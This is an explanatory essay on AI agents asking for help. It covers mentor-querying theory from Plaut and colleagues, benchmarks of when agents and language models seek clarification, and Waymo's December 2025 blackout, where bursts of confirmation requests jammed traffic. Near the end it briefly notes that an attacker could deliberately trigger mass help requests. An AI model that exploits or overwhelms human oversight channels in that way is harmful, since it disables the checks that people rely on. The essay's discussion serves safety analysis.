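*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a sequence of situations. In each one, the agent either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, who immediately shows it what to do. Each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never sees that probability. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities, so even if each action is 99.9% safe, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is only about 37%.

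The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows, so that the agent becomes nearly as safe as its mentor while relying on it less and less.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that advice carries over between similar situations. Let μ(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action y in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. For some constant L:

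|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

For example, if L is 0.1 and the two situations are 0.2 apart, using advice given for one situation in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.02.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking for help falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even with a perfect mentor. The situations may fall into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent find the right action in the next. The agent then has to guess in every region where it hasn't asked, and the small risks from these guesses add up.

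Their main theorem adds a condition that rules this out. The agent must know a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's, and this set must be simple enough to learn from in a setting where mistakes are harmless. (Two standard measures of complexity, the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension, define "simple enough". The weaker condition, a finite VC dimension, also requires situations that are not too concentrated in a few places.) An algorithm can then achieve both aims:

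1. It gives each candidate policy a weight. On a few randomly chosen steps, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. On the other steps, it picks a policy at random, with heavier ones more likely, and checks which action that policy recommends.
3. It looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor took that same action. If even that one is too different, it asks. Otherwise, it takes the action.

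The theorem shows that questions can become rare, but it is less useful as a practical guarantee. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on the share of steps with a question shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(4n + 2)) over T steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The limit falls to 10% after a million steps when n is 1, but only after 10^42 steps when n is 10. A real agent might ask far fewer questions than this limit allows, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

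*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn high rewards, in environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. Its bound has the same weakness when a situation takes many numbers to describe.

In both papers, the agent is only as safe as its mentor, and its measure of similarity has to reflect danger. The warehouse robot that ignores the colour of the tape would measure no distance between a safe area and a slippery one. If the mentor had told it to cross the safe area, it would cross the slippery one without asking.

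### Do agents know when to ask?

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had mastered their training tasks but had never worked with an expert. In a changed environment, each agent had to decide at every step whether to act itself or accept a penalty and hand control to the expert. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method came first in more than three environments.

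Asking for help at random, with a frequency tuned beforehand, worked surprisingly well. Simple measures of the agent's confidence in its next action significantly outperformed an out-of-distribution detector in 10 of the 19 environments, probably because how unfamiliar a scene looks is not a reliable guide to how hard it is to handle. A detector's alarm is therefore not always a good reason to ask for help. All the methods fell well short of what was possible in many environments.

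A different problem for language-model agents is that they often don't notice they need to ask. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks. In one database task, for instance, agents had to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". Agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about the missing or obscured information. The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

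| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The test is demanding because one missed gap is enough to fail a task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each gap, it would resolve all four gaps in a typical task only 14% of the time. Only 54% of its questions concerned a real gap.

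Training can improve this skill. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for finding gaps and asking relevant questions. It got better at both and solved more tasks, and practice on one kind of task also helped with the other. The four models in the table date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better without special training.

### When the whole fleet asks at once

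In all these experiments, help was available as soon as an agent asked. Waymo's driverless taxis could not always get help immediately on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025), hundreds of traffic signals went dark.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars had instructions to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car may request a confirmation check before it proceeds, and the outage caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog. Some responses came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

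*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five were crowding a single intersection. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled signals. It does not give the number of requests or the waiting times, so it is unclear how much of the congestion its cars caused.

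Dark signals were already a familiar kind of situation for these cars, but this time more of the cars met one at once. Suppose a support team can answer 20 requests a minute. If 200 requests are spread over a day, hardly any car has to wait. If they all arrive in the same minute, the last car waits ten minutes, even though each car behaves the same way in both cases. Checking one car at a time cannot detect this problem, and a low average rate of requests does not prevent it, because the requests can still arrive together.

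The same applies to stopping. One car waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but several can trap each other. According to an analysis from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the support system treats each car as independent. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

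Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and says they worked well in smaller outages. Afterwards, it began sending the whole fleet an update with information about regional power cuts, so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also said it would improve its emergency plans and expand its training for first responders.

The update does the opposite of state abstraction because it gives the cars another fact to consider. If it let them handle nine out of ten cases alone, the 200 requests in the example would become 20, and the last car would wait one minute instead of ten. But people would then check fewer of the cars' decisions while junctions are unusually chaotic.

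Information about power cuts may not help with the next disturbance that affects many cars at once. If the mobile network failed, for example, requests might not reach the support team at all. Waymo could prepare by simulating the whole fleet in one emergency, with a realistic number of support staff, and measuring the longest wait and how many cars block a road. An attacker who found an easy way to trigger requests could also cause a jam on purpose, so some simulations should include disturbances chosen to make as many cars as possible ask for help at the same time.
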